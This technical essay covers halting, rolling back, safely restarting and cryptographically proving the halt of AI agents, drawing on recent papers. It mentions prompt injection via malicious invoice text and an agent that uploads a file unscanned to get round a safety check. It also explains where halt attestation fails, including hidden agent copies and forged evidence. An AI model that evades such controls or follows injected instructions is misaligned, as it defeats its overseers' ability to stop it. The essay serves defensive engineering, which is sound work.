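A rollback also needs a list of completed actions. Most research on undoing agents' actions leaves this record inside the runtime that created it, according to *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026). In the paper's test of a harness that kept its plugins, sessions and recovery records in one process, a fault in that process lost every affected session. A forced kill could destroy an agent's undo information in the same way. The purchasing company should therefore keep its payment log at the gateway and include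 any cancellation deadline in each entry.

Programmers can write compensations in advance or leave a model to devise them after the halt. A prewritten refund request is predictable, and the company can test it before an emergency. But it covers only the situations its programmer anticipated, which may not include a supplier that has closed its account or shipped half the goods. A model can adapt to such details, but it can also misread the log or follow a malicious instruction hidden in an invoice. A model that is good at a task may still be bad at cleaning up afterwards. *UndoBench* (2026) tests this distinction directly with 36 workflows and 36 faults that interrupt them.

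*Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) combines the two approaches for cloud services. A model plans the recovery using only seven basic operations. Ordinary code checks the plan's scope, the types of effect and possible conflicts before anything runs. If the plan breaks a rule, the code returns the reason, and the model gets up to three attempts. A second model then reviews the accepted plan. These checks limit the damage a bad plan can do, but they do not ensure that the plan solves the problem. A similar check for refunds could require that the money come from the original supplier and not exceed the original payment, but it would not establish whether the company was owed a refund.

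A model can also draft reversing actions before any emergency. POLAR, a system by Kang and colleagues, relies on a list of tools and the actions that reverse them. It ignores model-drafted entries until somebody approves them. The purchasing company could have a model propose reversing actions for every new tool and have an engineer test them before the agent gets access to the tool. The recovery program would then run tested code in most cases and refer the rest to a person.

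### When undoing goes wrong

A compensation can fail like any other action. A bank may be unable to take back a transfer if the recipient has withdrawn the money. Microsoft advises programmers to record the progress of a compensation so that it can resume after a failure, and to make each step safe to repeat. A refund request therefore needs its own idempotency key. Some failures still need a person to fix them, so arc42 recommends an alert based on the age of the oldest unfinished saga. Otherwise, a refund could stay half-processed for months unnoticed.

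Each step of a saga takes effect immediately, so other people and programs may act on its results before the saga ends. Suppose a budget contains 10,000 euros and the agent reserves 4,000, leaving 6,000. Another department then reserves 1,000, leaving 5,000. If the recovery program restores the old figure of 10,000, it erases the other department's reservation. It should instead add 4,000 to the current figure, which gives 9,000. Correcting a figure may not be enough to undo effects outside the company. If the supplier has already shipped goods in response to the payment, cancelling the purchase means organising a return, and there may be a dispute over who pays for it.

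Restoring a checkpoint can also destroy evidence. If an attacker changed a supplier's bank account number in the ledger, restoring yesterday's copy would erase the false number, which is a clue to where the money went. The controller should therefore save the current state first. A compensation is less destructive because it usually adds a new entry and keeps the old one.

A broad rollback can also discard useful work. If an agent has processed 41 invoices since the last checkpoint and got only invoice 17 wrong, restoring the whole ledger would erase the 40 correct entries too. SagaLLM's dependency records could limit the reversal to the steps that relied on invoice 17. STRATUS stores the earlier state of individual objects, but its undo agent always reverses the whole repair. Chen and colleagues are exploring whether a model could choose which changes to undo.

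Ding and colleagues also list rollback as a new attack surface. For example, restoring an old checkpoint might bring back a permission that the company revoked during the halt. The recovery program should therefore leave credentials and permissions out of any restore.

### Freezing, finishing or undoing

After blocking the agent, an operator can freeze the unfinished work, finish the current unit, or undo the work. Freezing leaves everything as it is until a person decides what to do. Finishing the current unit means completing the smallest group of steps that leaves the records consistent, such as a payment and its ledger entry. Undoing means reversing the steps already taken or compensating for them. The agent stays blocked in every case, because a recovery program can finish or undo the work.

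A simple rule is to estimate the harm of each option and choose the lowest:

- Freezing: the harm per hour of leaving the work unfinished, multiplied by the hours until somebody decides, plus the cost of settling it then.
- Finishing: the expected harm from the remaining steps.
- Undoing: the cost of the compensations, plus the probability that they fail multiplied by the harm if they do.

If the estimates are close or little more than guesses, the operator should freeze the work, provided it is already in a safe state. Freezing keeps the other two options open and gives someone time to investigate. The operator should apply the rule to each task separately, because one halt may interrupt several with different risks.

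Consider an agent that is upgrading a cloud service. It shuts down all running copies, installs a patch and starts three new copies. In an example from Chen and colleagues, severity starts at 15, rises to 22 during the upgrade and falls to 11 if it succeeds. With a faulty patch, it rises to 24 and then to 30. If the halt arrives while the service is down, freezing leaves customers without it. Undoing returns severity to 15, assuming that undo works. If *p* is the probability that the patch is faulty, the expected severity after finishing is:

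11(1 − *p*) + 30*p* = 11 + 19*p*

This equals 15 when *p* is about 0.21, so the operator should finish the upgrade if the chance of a faulty patch is below about 21%, and otherwise undo it. A halt caused by an unrelated network fault might leave that chance at 2%, but if the agent itself is under suspicion, undoing is safer. The calculation leaves out the option of finishing the upgrade and undoing it only if it fails, which would favour finishing if the service can tolerate a brief period at severity 30.

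Suppose the halt arrives after the bank has paid invoice 17 but before the agent has updated the ledger. The recovery program should record the payment in any case, because a correct ledger does no harm, but it should hold the confirmation email. The difficult decision is whether to ask the bank to recall the payment now or wait until the accountant examines the invoice tomorrow.

Assume that a recall has a 60% chance of recovering the money today but only 10% tomorrow, because a fraudster would move it quickly. If the invoice is fraudulent, waiting costs an average of half the payment, or 2,000 euros. If it is genuine, an unnecessary recall costs 50 euros in fees and late-payment charges. With *f* as the probability of fraud, the expected costs are equal when:

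2,000*f* = 50(1 − *f*)

This gives *f* ≈ 0.024, so even a 3% chance of fraud justifies an immediate recall. If the accountant suspects only a duplicate payment to a long-standing supplier, the supplier would probably return the money as readily next week as today. Waiting then costs almost nothing, so the company can compare the two invoices before recalling anything.

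## Restarting from saved state

After the accountant has dealt with invoice 17, the company may want to restart its purchasing agent. Loading the latest checkpoint and letting the agent continue can go wrong even if the checkpoint is perfect, because this returns the agent to an earlier state without reversing what has since happened at the bank and the suppliers. The agent may then repeat a request it has already made. A language model may also phrase the request differently the second time, so other systems may not recognise it as a repeat.

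### A 500-dollar transfer that becomes 1,000

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both problems with an agent that has to send Bob 500 dollars. The framework saves a checkpoint. The agent then generates a random reference for the transfer, and the bank pays. Before the framework can save another checkpoint, a malformed reply from a receipt service crashes the agent. The framework restores the earlier checkpoint, which has no record of the transfer, so the agent sends the money again with a new reference. The bank detects duplicates by comparing references, so it finds no match and pays again. Bob now has 1,000 dollars, and the bank's records show two ordinary transfers.

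The reference works as an idempotency key, but the agent created it after the checkpoint, so the restore erased it. Setting the model to always pick its most likely next word would not reliably reproduce the reference, because small rounding differences in GPU calculations can still change the output. The agents in Li's tests of slow requests nearly always reused their keys, but unlike a restored agent, they still had the first attempt in their history.

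Zheng and colleagues tested this with the coding agent Claude Code, running on the open model Qwen3-32B, and with simulated services that included a bank. They placed each checkpoint just before the irreversible action. All ten restored runs produced a duplicate, while none of the ten runs without a restore did. With only ten restored runs, the true rate could be as low as about 69% (at 95% confidence). The checkpoint placement also ensured that the transfer fell into the gap, so the result does not measure how often ordinary restarts go wrong. They did not test the most obvious remedy, which is to give the restored agent its old reference back.

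A restore can also revive a used approval. Suppose a manager gives an agent a single-use approval to delete one customer's data, and the agent uses it. If somebody then restores the agent to a state saved between receiving the approval and using it, the agent holds the approval again and has no record of using it. In the experiment, a server that checked only the approval's signature accepted reused approvals in both trials. Two trials are very few, but the result follows from the design, since a signature is still valid after its first use. When the server also recorded which approvals had been used, it rejected every reuse, though the paper does not give the number of attempts. Zheng and colleagues also cite a user's report that a single-use token reappeared after a restore in HashiCorp Vault, a widely used program for storing secrets.

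### Five ways a faithful restore can fail

In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu and colleagues identify five failures, including duplicate payments, that can occur even when the checkpoint is intact and the restore software works correctly.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing state | The checkpoint omits something the agent needs. | The agent's notes say that a configuration file passed its checks, but the crash destroyed that file and the system rebuilt it from an unchecked template. |
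| Mismatched state | The checkpoint combines parts from different moments. | The notes date from after a successful software test, but the restored file dates from before the repair that made the test succeed. |
| Outdated assumption | The outside world has changed since the checkpoint. | A saved list of recipients for confidential documents still includes an employee who has left. |
| Different replay | A repeated step has a different result. | A random selection of tests finds a defect, but after a restore another selection misses it and the software goes out. |
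| Forgotten effect | The restore erases the record of an action that took effect. | An agent obtains a new password for a cloud service, crashes before recording it and requests another, which leaves the first active and untracked. |

Wu and colleagues measured how often these failures occur on 347 tasks from two benchmarks. They used 241 command-line tasks from TerminalBench and 106 tasks from AgentBench, where agents operate a computer, a database or a simulated household. An agent based on the model DeepSeek-v4 ran every task under five frameworks, for a total of 1,735 executions. Three of the frameworks were LangGraph, Cline and E2B. The other two were CrewAI, which saves the framework's own records as LangGraph does, and Hermes, which saves workspace files as Cline does. For each execution, the researchers restored one randomly chosen checkpoint with the framework's own restore function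 and repeated the later steps where necessary. The table shows how many of each framework's 347 executions had each failure.

| Framework | Missing state | Mismatched state | Outdated assumption | Different replay | Forgotten effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 300 | 0 | 99 | 228 | 17 |
| CrewAI | 328 | 0 | 0 | 276 | 7 |
| Hermes | 254 | 240 | 44 | 220 | 11 |
| Cline | 284 | 249 | 0 | 275 | 4 |
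| E2B | 0 | 0 | 55 | 175 | 1 |
| All (of 1,735) | 1,166 | 489 | 198 | 1,174 | 40 |

E2B avoids the first two failures because it saves a sandbox's files and memory together. LangGraph and CrewAI save consistent records but leave out the workspace files. Hermes and Cline save the files but can restore them to a different point in time than the conversation. More complete checkpoints do not solve the other problems, and half of the E2B executions still took a different path when repeated.

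Wu and colleagues counted any difference that could change a task's outcome as a hazard, whether or not it did harm. They also warn against using the table as a security ranking, because the frameworks save at different times. Forgotten effects appear in only 2.3% of executions because few of the benchmark tasks act on outside services. A purchasing agent spends much of its time on such actions, so that percentage is a poor guide to its risk.

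### Reconciling the log with outside services

A safe restart begins while the gateway still blocks the agent and before the model runs. A recovery program reads the gateway's log, which the restore must not change, and lists every action since the checkpoint. It then uses the stored idempotency keys to look up the outcomes in each service. It should also fetch the services' own lists and look for entries missing from the log. The first check would have found Bob's 500 dollars, and the second could find an untracked cloud password. This reconciliation addresses forgotten effects, provided the service can report what happened.

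Changing when the agent records its progress cannot replace a log that records the start and the outcome of each action separately. If the agent marks a payment as done only after making it, a crash between the two steps leads to a second payment. If it marks the payment as done beforehand, the same crash means the payment is never made. Wu and colleagues tested both orders on 96 workflows involving payments, messages and changes to resources, injecting a failure between the two steps. Recovery repeated or skipped the action in 90 workflows when the agent recorded it afterwards and in 93 when the agent recorded it beforehand. These rates apply only to crashes at that exact moment.

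Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, measured how much querying the service helps a system determine whether an action happened before a crash. In 100 simulated crashes just after an action took effect, a system with a log and idempotency keys but no query caused no duplicates, but it could never establish whether the action had happened. With the query, it established this in all 100 cases. The results were the same on Windows and Linux. The study is a preprint by one researcher, and it used a local database built for the test, which responds more reliably than a bank's system might.

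The full set of safeguards, which also included permission checks and tamper-evident records, reduced throughput on Linux from 319 operations per second to 42. That slowdown would hardly matter for an agent that pays one invoice every ten seconds. A more serious problem appeared when Xu injected faults into the writing of those records. The system left 75 of 100 actions unresolved because it would not mark an action as complete without evidence.

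### Rechecking permissions and assumptions

Ding and colleagues, who warn that a restore can bring back withdrawn permissions, also complain that researchers treat rollback as a feature to add and rarely require that it leave an agent's authority no wider than before. Zhang's runtime, Agent libOS, does enforce this. When it starts a new process from a checkpoint, it applies roughly this rule:

permissions after restart = saved permissions ∩ current permissions ∩ limits of the task

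The symbol ∩ means that a permission must appear in all three sets. Suppose the purchasing agent's checkpoint lets it read invoices, make payments and email suppliers. During the halt, the accountant withdraws its permission to make payments and the company lets it read contracts. If the task allows all four, the restarted agent can read invoices and email suppliers. It cannot make payments, because that permission is no longer current, and it cannot read contracts, because that permission was not in the checkpoint. Agent libOS also removes permissions with a limited number of uses and discards actions the model had proposed but not yet carried out.

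Zhang tested the runtime on 33 scripted tasks, without a language model. The complete version allowed none of the unauthorised effects that the tests checked for. A version without the permission reduction allowed one, leaving the other 32 tasks safe. This confirms that reducing permissions can make a difference, but one blocked effect in a developer's own test is weak evidence of how much it would help elsewhere.

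The recovery program should also recheck facts that the saved plan relies on, such as a supplier's bank account number or the amount left in a budget. This deals with outdated assumptions only if the saved state is specific enough to check. For example, a saved date is easier to check than the word "now". Wu and colleagues found 1,357 expressions in their runs whose meaning depends on when or where somebody reads them, including 222 uses of "now".

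Earlier judgements also need to be rechecked. If the system saves a file's hash when it records that the file passed its checks, the recovery program can compare that hash with the restored file's hash and repeat the checks if they differ. This catches many cases of missing and mismatched state. However, no program can recheck an assumption that nobody recorded, and a fact can change again after the check. Agent libOS therefore repeats its permission checks immediately before each action that goes to an outside service.

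### Keeping used credentials invalid

Each service that accepts one-time approvals must keep its own record of which ones have been used, and no restore may change that record. An agent that has used an approval to delete a customer's data then cannot use it again, even if its restored memory shows the approval as unused.

When an action's outcome is unknown, Agent libOS counts its approval as used and makes it available again only if it can establish that the action never started. At startup, it finishes any reconciliation with outside services before clearing leftover permissions, because clearing them first could destroy an approval that the agent was still entitled to use. Counting the approval as used when the outcome is unknown may force a manager to approve the same deletion twice, but that is less harmful than deleting the wrong person's data.

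### Replay or fork

The agent now has to get from the checkpoint to the point where it stopped. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes logging every model output and tool reply so that a restarted task can reuse them up to the point of failure. *AgentRewind* (2026) already restores earlier outputs and results from such a log. In Bob's transfer, the harness would replay the model's original request, including its reference, and supply the bank's recorded confirmation without contacting the bank. Every step in the log therefore replays as it first happened, and the model chooses again only after the last one.

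Agent frameworks do not reliably resume without repeating completed work. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested five of them with scripted programs instead of models. CrewAI repeated completed actions, contrary to its documentation. LangGraph did not repeat recorded work after an ordinary interruption, but did after a forced kill with SIGKILL. An agent might therefore restart correctly if it stopped within the halt controller's time limit, but repeat work if the controller had to kill it.

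An exact replay can repeat a mistake, for example if a malicious instruction in an invoice misled the agent. Zheng and colleagues propose a rule called replay-or-fork for such cases. A separate language model compares each request from the restored agent with the log. If only incidental details such as the reference or the time differ, the system returns the recorded result. If the recipient or the amount differs, the system blocks the request and shows the agent the earlier one. The agent can then proceed only by explicitly declaring a new branch, called a fork. If a request would reuse a credential that has already been used, the system warns the agent before it tries. Zheng and colleagues did not implement this remedy, and they acknowledge that the comparing model could make mistakes or be deceived.

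Recognising repeats by comparing requests is difficult because two identical payments can both be legitimate. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) examined recorded runs in AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps, in which an agent's code failed partway and the agent tried again. They calculated which changes the system would have matched as repeats by comparing the content of requests. It would have matched every harmful change in 14 to 18 of 30 harmful recoveries, depending on how strict the comparison was. But it would also have matched changes that the task required in 30 recoveries, most of them harmless ones. For example, an agent may have to put a product back in a shopping cart after emptying it.

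Relying on the model for identifiers did not help either. In a pilot that tested one small model on 17 interrupted tasks, the model invented new identifiers for work it had already done. The gateway should therefore assign each payment's reference and tie it to something stable, such as the invoice number. A company that pays invoices in instalments would also need the instalment number.

### Releasing the halt

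Before the agent acts again, a person should review the unresolved outcomes, the withdrawn permissions and the assumptions that no longer hold, and decide whether to replay or fork. The reviewer also has to confirm that the problem that caused the halt is fixed, because otherwise the restart will bring it back.

The release must work only once. Khan had several processes resume from the same human approval at the same moment. In 36 of 40 test settings, all of them carried out the approved action. His fix records the use of the approval in shared storage so that only one process can proceed. The halt controller can handle its release the same way to avoid starting two copies of the purchasing agent.

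Requiring a person also limits the number of restarts, which matters when a check depends on chance. Suppose a random selection of tests has a 70% chance of finding a defect, and each time it does, the agent crashes before recording the result. Replay cannot help, because the log contains nothing to replay. If the agent restarts automatically up to four times, the chance that at least one of its five attempts misses the defect is:

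1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

With a single attempt, the chance would be 0.30. A reviewer who notices repeated crashes at the same step can stop the series and order the full set of tests.

### What can still go wrong

The reviewer may have to release the agent with some invoices excluded because their outcomes are still unknown. Restoring one agent can also cause problems when other agents depend on it. *DART* (2026) deals with systems that roll back one failed part while other parts keep the results they built on it. The restored part may then match no valid earlier history, even though the software restored it correctly. For example, if the company restored only the program that approves invoices, the payment program might already have acted on an approval that no longer exists. Rechecking finds this only if somebody has recorded the link between the approval and the payment program's action.

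The restarted agent can also make new mistakes. Trofimov and Novikov estimate that about a quarter of recoveries after partly completed work left harm behind, with a 95% interval from 16% to 34%. A third of the harmful recoveries in their sample involved deletions or wrong new actions, such as ordering a product nobody had asked for, rather than duplicates. Idempotency keys and recorded results offer little protection against these. The rate for a halted agent could be quite different, because the sample consists mostly of shopping tasks and older or smaller models, and its agents were continuing after an error rather than restarting from a checkpoint.

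A recovering agent may also find a way around a safety check. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) describes an agent that has to scan a file before uploading it. If the scanner is unavailable, the agent might use another scanner, or it might upload the file unscanned with a different tool. Both routes complete the task. The gateway can block the unscanned upload by requiring a valid scan whichever tool the agent uses.

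If the reviewer does not trust the saved conversation at all, the company can leave it for the investigators and start a fresh agent. *Tracking State Footprints* suggests giving this agent the record of what its predecessor changed. The new purchasing agent would receive the reconciled list of payments and the open invoices, but not the text that may have misled the old one.

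## Proving that a halt took place

Suppose the company wants to start a new purchasing agent, but its bank blocked its payment access after the fraudulent invoices and will restore it only when an outside auditor has confirmed that the old agent has stopped. The accountant can write that she stopped the agent, and the company can hand over its log, but it could do both while the agent was still running. Cryptography can show who approved a record and whether anyone has changed it since, but showing that the record was true to begin with is a separate problem and, for a halt, a harder one.

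### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns data of any length into a short number of fixed length, called the hash. The same data always produces the same hash, and with a good function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that share one. If the auditor receives the 32-byte hash of the agent's snapshot, the auditor can detect whether the company later replaces the snapshot with an edited one.

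A digital signature shows who approved a message. The signer has a secret private key and a related public key that anyone may have. A program calculates the signature from the private key and the message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. If a single character of the message changes, the check fails. Unlike the shared secret key in Forzani's GPU circuit, the public key can only be used to check signatures, so an auditor who has it cannot forge one.

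A signature identifies a key, not a person. Anyone who steals the accountant's private key can sign in her name.

### How a hash chain exposes an altered entry

A log becomes a hash chain when each entry's hash also covers the previous entry's hash. A toy version multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the payment amount, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder. The first entry uses 0 as the previous hash. If the first entry's hash is 203 and the second payment is 4,000, the sum for the second entry is 7 × 203 + 4,000 = 5,421, which gives a hash of 436.

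| Entry | Payment in euros | Original hash | Hash if entry 2 becomes 400 euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 203 | 203 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 436 | 824 |
| 3 | 900 | 961 | 686 |

If a forger changes the 4,000 to 400 and leaves the stored hashes alone, the auditor calculates 824 for entry 2, finds 436 in the log and knows that something is wrong. If the forger also recalculates the hashes from entry 2 on, the log is consistent but ends in 686 instead of 961. Deleting entry 3 also leaves a valid chain, which ends in 436. An auditor who already has the number 961 will notice either change, so the chain protects the log only if the last hash is somewhere the forger cannot reach.

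A forger could defeat the toy function by changing 4,000 to 3,003, which gives the same hash. Nobody knows how to find such a substitute when the hash function is SHA-256.

### Devices that guard the key

An agent that can read files on its machine can often read the private keys stored there. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) describes keys kept in plain files, environment variables and container memory, where any program the agent can reach has access to them. A hardware security module (HSM) is a separate device that stores the key and signs the data programs send it, so they receive signatures but never the key.

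Engineers call such a device tamper-resistant if it is hard to break into and tamper-evident if a break-in leaves traces. Calling it "tamper-proof" would overstate its security, because an attacker with enough time and equipment may get through any casing. The US government standard FIPS 140-3 grades cryptographic devices at four levels. The table lists the main physical requirements, which atsec (2019) and AMD's *Physical Security* both describe.

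| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components |
| 2 | An opaque cover that shows signs of tampering |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that detects the opening of covers or doors and immediately erases unprotected secrets |
| 4 | Detection and response around the entire device, plus protection against deliberately induced faults |

Levels 3 and 4 also deal with attackers who push the device outside its normal operating conditions, for example with an unusual voltage. According to Corsec's *FIPS 140-3*, Level 2 requires the device to check a user's role, while Level 3 requires it to check the user's identity. A Level 3 device can therefore distinguish the accountant from her colleagues, which is useful for a halt.

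Entrust's *What Is FIPS 140-3?* advises buyers to check which device version, configuration and operating conditions the certificate covers. The certificate does not cover the halt controller that sends requests to the device. This matters because, as Sambrook and Sovio point out, once a program has opened a signing session, the HSM cannot distinguish a request the operator wanted from one that malicious text planted in the agent's input. They added five layers of software checks in front of the hardware, which reduced the success rate of such attacks from 18.1% to zero in their own test of 144 cases. For halt records, a company can avoid most of this problem by letting only the halt controller, not the agent, request signatures.

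### Attester, verifier and relying party

Remote attestation lets a distant party check signed evidence about a device's state. *RFC 9334*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, divides the work among three roles. The attester produces evidence about itself, the verifier compares that evidence with the values it expects, and the relying party uses the verifier's result to make a decision. Here, the company's halt controller and its HSM together are the attester, the auditor is the verifier and the bank is the relying party. The bank needs to trust only the auditor's signature and does not have to understand every hardware manufacturer's evidence format.

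Birkholz and colleagues also separate the part of the attester that collects and signs evidence from the part that the evidence describes. The two must be isolated, or the described part could forge evidence about itself. For example, a purchasing agent with access to the halt controller could report that it had halted while it was still running.

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in many computers, relies on another component to supply it with values and does not actively inspect the computer itself. Its evidence is therefore only as good as that component. A hardware security module (HSM) that signs halt records depends on the halt controller in the same way.

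### Building a signed halt record

The controller must halt the agent without waiting to produce the proof. At 10:04 the accountant signs the halt order, and by 10:06 the controller has blocked the agent, saved its state and killed its processes. At 10:20:00 the auditor asks for proof by sending a challenge, which is an unpredictable random number. The controller checks again that nothing is running, assembles the record and sends it to the hardware security module (HSM) for signing.

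| Part of the record | Example | Auditor's check |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge | The auditor's random number | It is the number the auditor sent. |
| Order | The accountant's signed order | Her signature is valid, and she had authority over this agent at 10:04. |
| Counter | 58 | The previous record had number 57. |
| Scope | The agent, two machines, its credentials and a Friday payment script | The list matches the register of everything the agent had created. |
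| Time | Halt complete at 10:06 | The time falls between the order and the challenge. |
| Log | Hash of the last entry | Recalculating the whole chain gives the same hash. |
| Saved state | Hash of the snapshot | Recalculating it from the stored snapshot gives the same hash. |
| Signature | The HSM's signature over everything above | It matches the public key that the auditor has on file for this HSM. |

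Without the challenge, the company could show the auditor a genuine record from a halt last March. Because the record contains today's random number, the HSM must have signed it after 10:20:00. Birkholz and colleagues warn that the random number dates only the signature, and the facts in the record may be much older. The signer has to make sure that they still hold, so the controller repeats its check.

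The HSM raises the counter with each new record and has no command to lower it. If the auditor receives number 58 after number 56, somebody has held back record 57. The auditor can also reject an old record whose number it has already accepted.

The time is less reliable than it looks because, according to Birkholz and colleagues, many protected environments have no trustworthy clock of their own and take the time from outside. The auditor can use its own clock to establish that the HSM signed after the challenge was sent and before the reply arrived, perhaps two seconds later. The auditor still has to take the controller's word that the halt was complete at 10:06, though the bank can compare that time with when it received the last payment instruction.

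### Records that exist today

*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) comes closest to such a record. When an agent has halted and cannot clear the problem itself, the surrounding software assembles a block of evidence with the time, the cause, a unique identifier, a measure of drift in the agent's behaviour, and hashes of its approved configuration and its log. A named person adds a second block with a decision (resume, refuse or recalibrate), the reason and the scope, then signs both blocks with a private key.

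Fernandez altered or forged each of 200 such records in nine ways, and the checking software rejected all 1,800 results. This suggests the program works, but any sound signature scheme should reject them. His test of repeated records is more instructive. He submitted one valid record 1,000 times within the five minutes for which the software considers a record fresh. When the software relied only on the time check, it accepted all 1,000, 999 of them wrongly. When it also kept a list of identifiers it had already accepted, it accepted the record once.

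He also tested a version in which at least two people have to sign. In 2,000 attempts, an attacker with one person's key never got a record accepted. The log uses a hash chain with a secret key, and the software detected five kinds of tampering in all 500 trials. The trials did not include deleting the log's last entries, which a hash chain alone cannot detect.

A weak point in the design is that the software that ran the agent also writes the evidence. An attacker who controls that software cannot forge a person's signature, but could give that person false facts to sign. Fernandez ran the tests himself, entirely in software. Even a perfect record of this kind would prove who decided what should happen after a halt, but it would not prove that the agent had stopped.

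Some commercial products implement parts of this idea. MuleSoft states that its Agent Kill Switch writes a hash-chained record of who intervened, when, at what scope and with what effect, but its announcement doesn't mention hardware attestation. ZeroCopy, which sells signing software for trading agents, keeps the signing key in a protected environment on Amazon's cloud. It issues a signed record of every request, including refused ones, with an attestation from Amazon's hardware. ZeroCopy claims that nobody can forge these records, but someone could still withhold one. Its published example includes a request identifier but no rising counter that would reveal a missing record.

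These are vendors' descriptions of their own products. As of late November 2026, searches of the published literature had found no independently evaluated system that attests to halts.

### What the HSM cannot check

If the halt record passes all the auditor's checks, the auditor knows that the accountant ordered the halt, that the HSM signed after 10:20:00 and that nobody has since changed the log or the snapshot. This doesn't prove that the agent has stopped, because the HSM signs the controller's line "all processes ended" without checking whether it is true. The signature is still valid if the controller has a fault, or if a second copy of the agent is running on a machine missing from the register.

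An HSM can attest only to events inside itself, such as receiving a valid order, raising its counter, refusing a request or destroying a key. It has no connection to the processor's circuits, so it cannot detect whether they are still computing. The evidence of a halt is much stronger if the agent depends on one of the events the HSM can attest to.

### Keys the agent cannot act without

Suppose the bank accepts only payment instructions signed with a particular key, and that key exists only in the HSM. Once the HSM stops signing with it, the agent cannot pay, whatever else it does. The HSM can accurately attest that it has stopped, because signing happens inside the device. ZeroCopy's product works this way, and signing also fails if the agent cannot reach the protected environment.

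ZeroCopy acknowledges that after the kill switch is on, the agent "can still run, reason, and queue decisions". Blocking payments may be enough for the bank when the agent makes purchases, but when a model is searching for software flaws, the computation itself may be the danger. The method also covers only actions that need the key, so the purchasing agent could still email suppliers unless the mail server also required a signature.

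A company can also encrypt the model and keep the decryption key off the machine that runs it. Birkholz and colleagues describe manufacturers who release such a key only after a device passes attestation. Withholding the key after a halt prevents anyone from loading the encrypted copy again, but it does not affect a copy already decrypted in GPU memory.

Destroying a key is better evidence than refusing to use it, because the next command can end a refusal. But the company will probably want to pay invoices again, and would then have to register a new key with the bank. If a backup of the old key exists on another HSM, the attested destruction proves very little. For an ordinary halt, a refusal with a recorded counter is more practical.

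### Measured boot and attested processors

Measured boot produces evidence about the software a computer started with. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, code in read-only memory first measures the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system, by recording its hash. The bootloader then measures the core of the operating system before starting it, and that core could measure the next program. Each program's hash is recorded by the one before it, so no program has to supply its own. The verifier then compares the hashes with those of approved software.

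After saving the agent's state, the company could restart the machine with a minimal system that contains no agent and have the TPM sign the measurements. This would show the auditor that the machine started without the agent, but somebody could load it afterwards. Birkholz and colleagues concede that a device's state can always change just after it produces its evidence. Repeated challenges shorten the time in which such a change could go undetected, but cannot eliminate it.

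Processors with confidential computing can attest to software more directly. They run it in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that even the machine's operator should not be able to read or change. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes the resulting report, which contains a measurement of the running software and the identity of the machine, signed with a key that nobody can extract from the hardware. The report can cover the agent's software and the model's parameters. The paper adds that knowing an agent runs on verified hardware is not enough to govern it.

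Proving a halt requires evidence that a program is absent, but attestation reports are better suited to showing that a certain program is present. If the agent's environment stops sending reports, it may have ended, or somebody may have cut its connection. Even a report that one environment is empty does not rule out another on the same machine. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) notes that attestation does not reveal how a chip's resources are used. It adds that high-end GPUs such as Nvidia's H100 have no built-in sealed log, and that anyone who controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the chip's usage counters.

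*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a guarantee processor that issues verifiable receipts for what data an AI chip processed and how. An absence of new receipts would be evidence of a halt only if the chip could not work without issuing them. That restriction would have to be built into the hardware, and the design is still a proposal.

### Proofs of memory erasure

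An auditor could also ask for proof that the agent is no longer in a machine's memory. In a proof of erasure, the verifier makes the device fill its memory with random data and then checks that the data is there. If the data fills the memory, no room is left for the old program.

*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) describes the earliest of these methods, from 2010. The verifier sends a random value as large as the device's memory, and the device calculates a keyed hash of the whole value, using the last bits it received as the key. Because the key arrives last, the device must store the whole value before it can calculate the hash. Later methods send a short random seed and have the device generate the rest, which reduces network traffic but requires more calculation.

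A device could cheat by getting the answer from another computer. Most older methods assume that the device is isolated during the test. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024) drops this assumption by timing the replies. The verifier asks for randomly chosen blocks of data, and a device that has to fetch them from a distant computer answers too late.

Gil-Pons and colleagues compared seven methods for proving that a device has erased its memory, using three small microcontrollers with 138 to 440 kilobytes of memory. All seven methods worked, though slow devices took several seconds. No method was best in every setting. One can guarantee that only a thirty-second of the memory is erased. The three with the strongest security proofs can't guarantee full erasure either. In one example with 8 kilobytes of memory and 71 timed questions, they guarantee 90% erasure,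 with at most a one in a thousand chance that a cheating device passes.

The systems in these experiments were far smaller than a server with eight GPUs and 640 GB of GPU memory. Filling that memory with random data would take about as long as saving it, roughly a minute in the earlier illustration, which is tolerable. The memory that might not be overwritten would be a more serious problem. If the guarantee were again 90%, up to 64 GB could stay untouched, and a model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each needs only 16 GB. The proof would also not cover copies on disk, from which somebody could reload the model a minute later.

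Nvidia's GPUs already overwrite memory when they free it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2025 security study, traced the commands through the driver and found that in confidential-computing mode a separate security processor on the chip does the overwriting and accepts only signed commands, so untrusted software cannot tamper with the request. The overwriting keeps the next user from reading leftover data, but it is not a test that an outside auditor can set and check.

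Monfared and colleagues propose tests that might work on GPUs without trusted hardware. One checks whether data is in the GPU's own memory by measuring how fast the chip can hash it, since fetching it from elsewhere takes longer. Others time a calculation, which takes longer to finish if the chip is also doing hidden work. The researchers present these tests as indications, not proofs. The tests use power and need a running chip, so they are better suited to a GPU that has moved on to other work than to one that should be off.

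### Measuring power and network traffic

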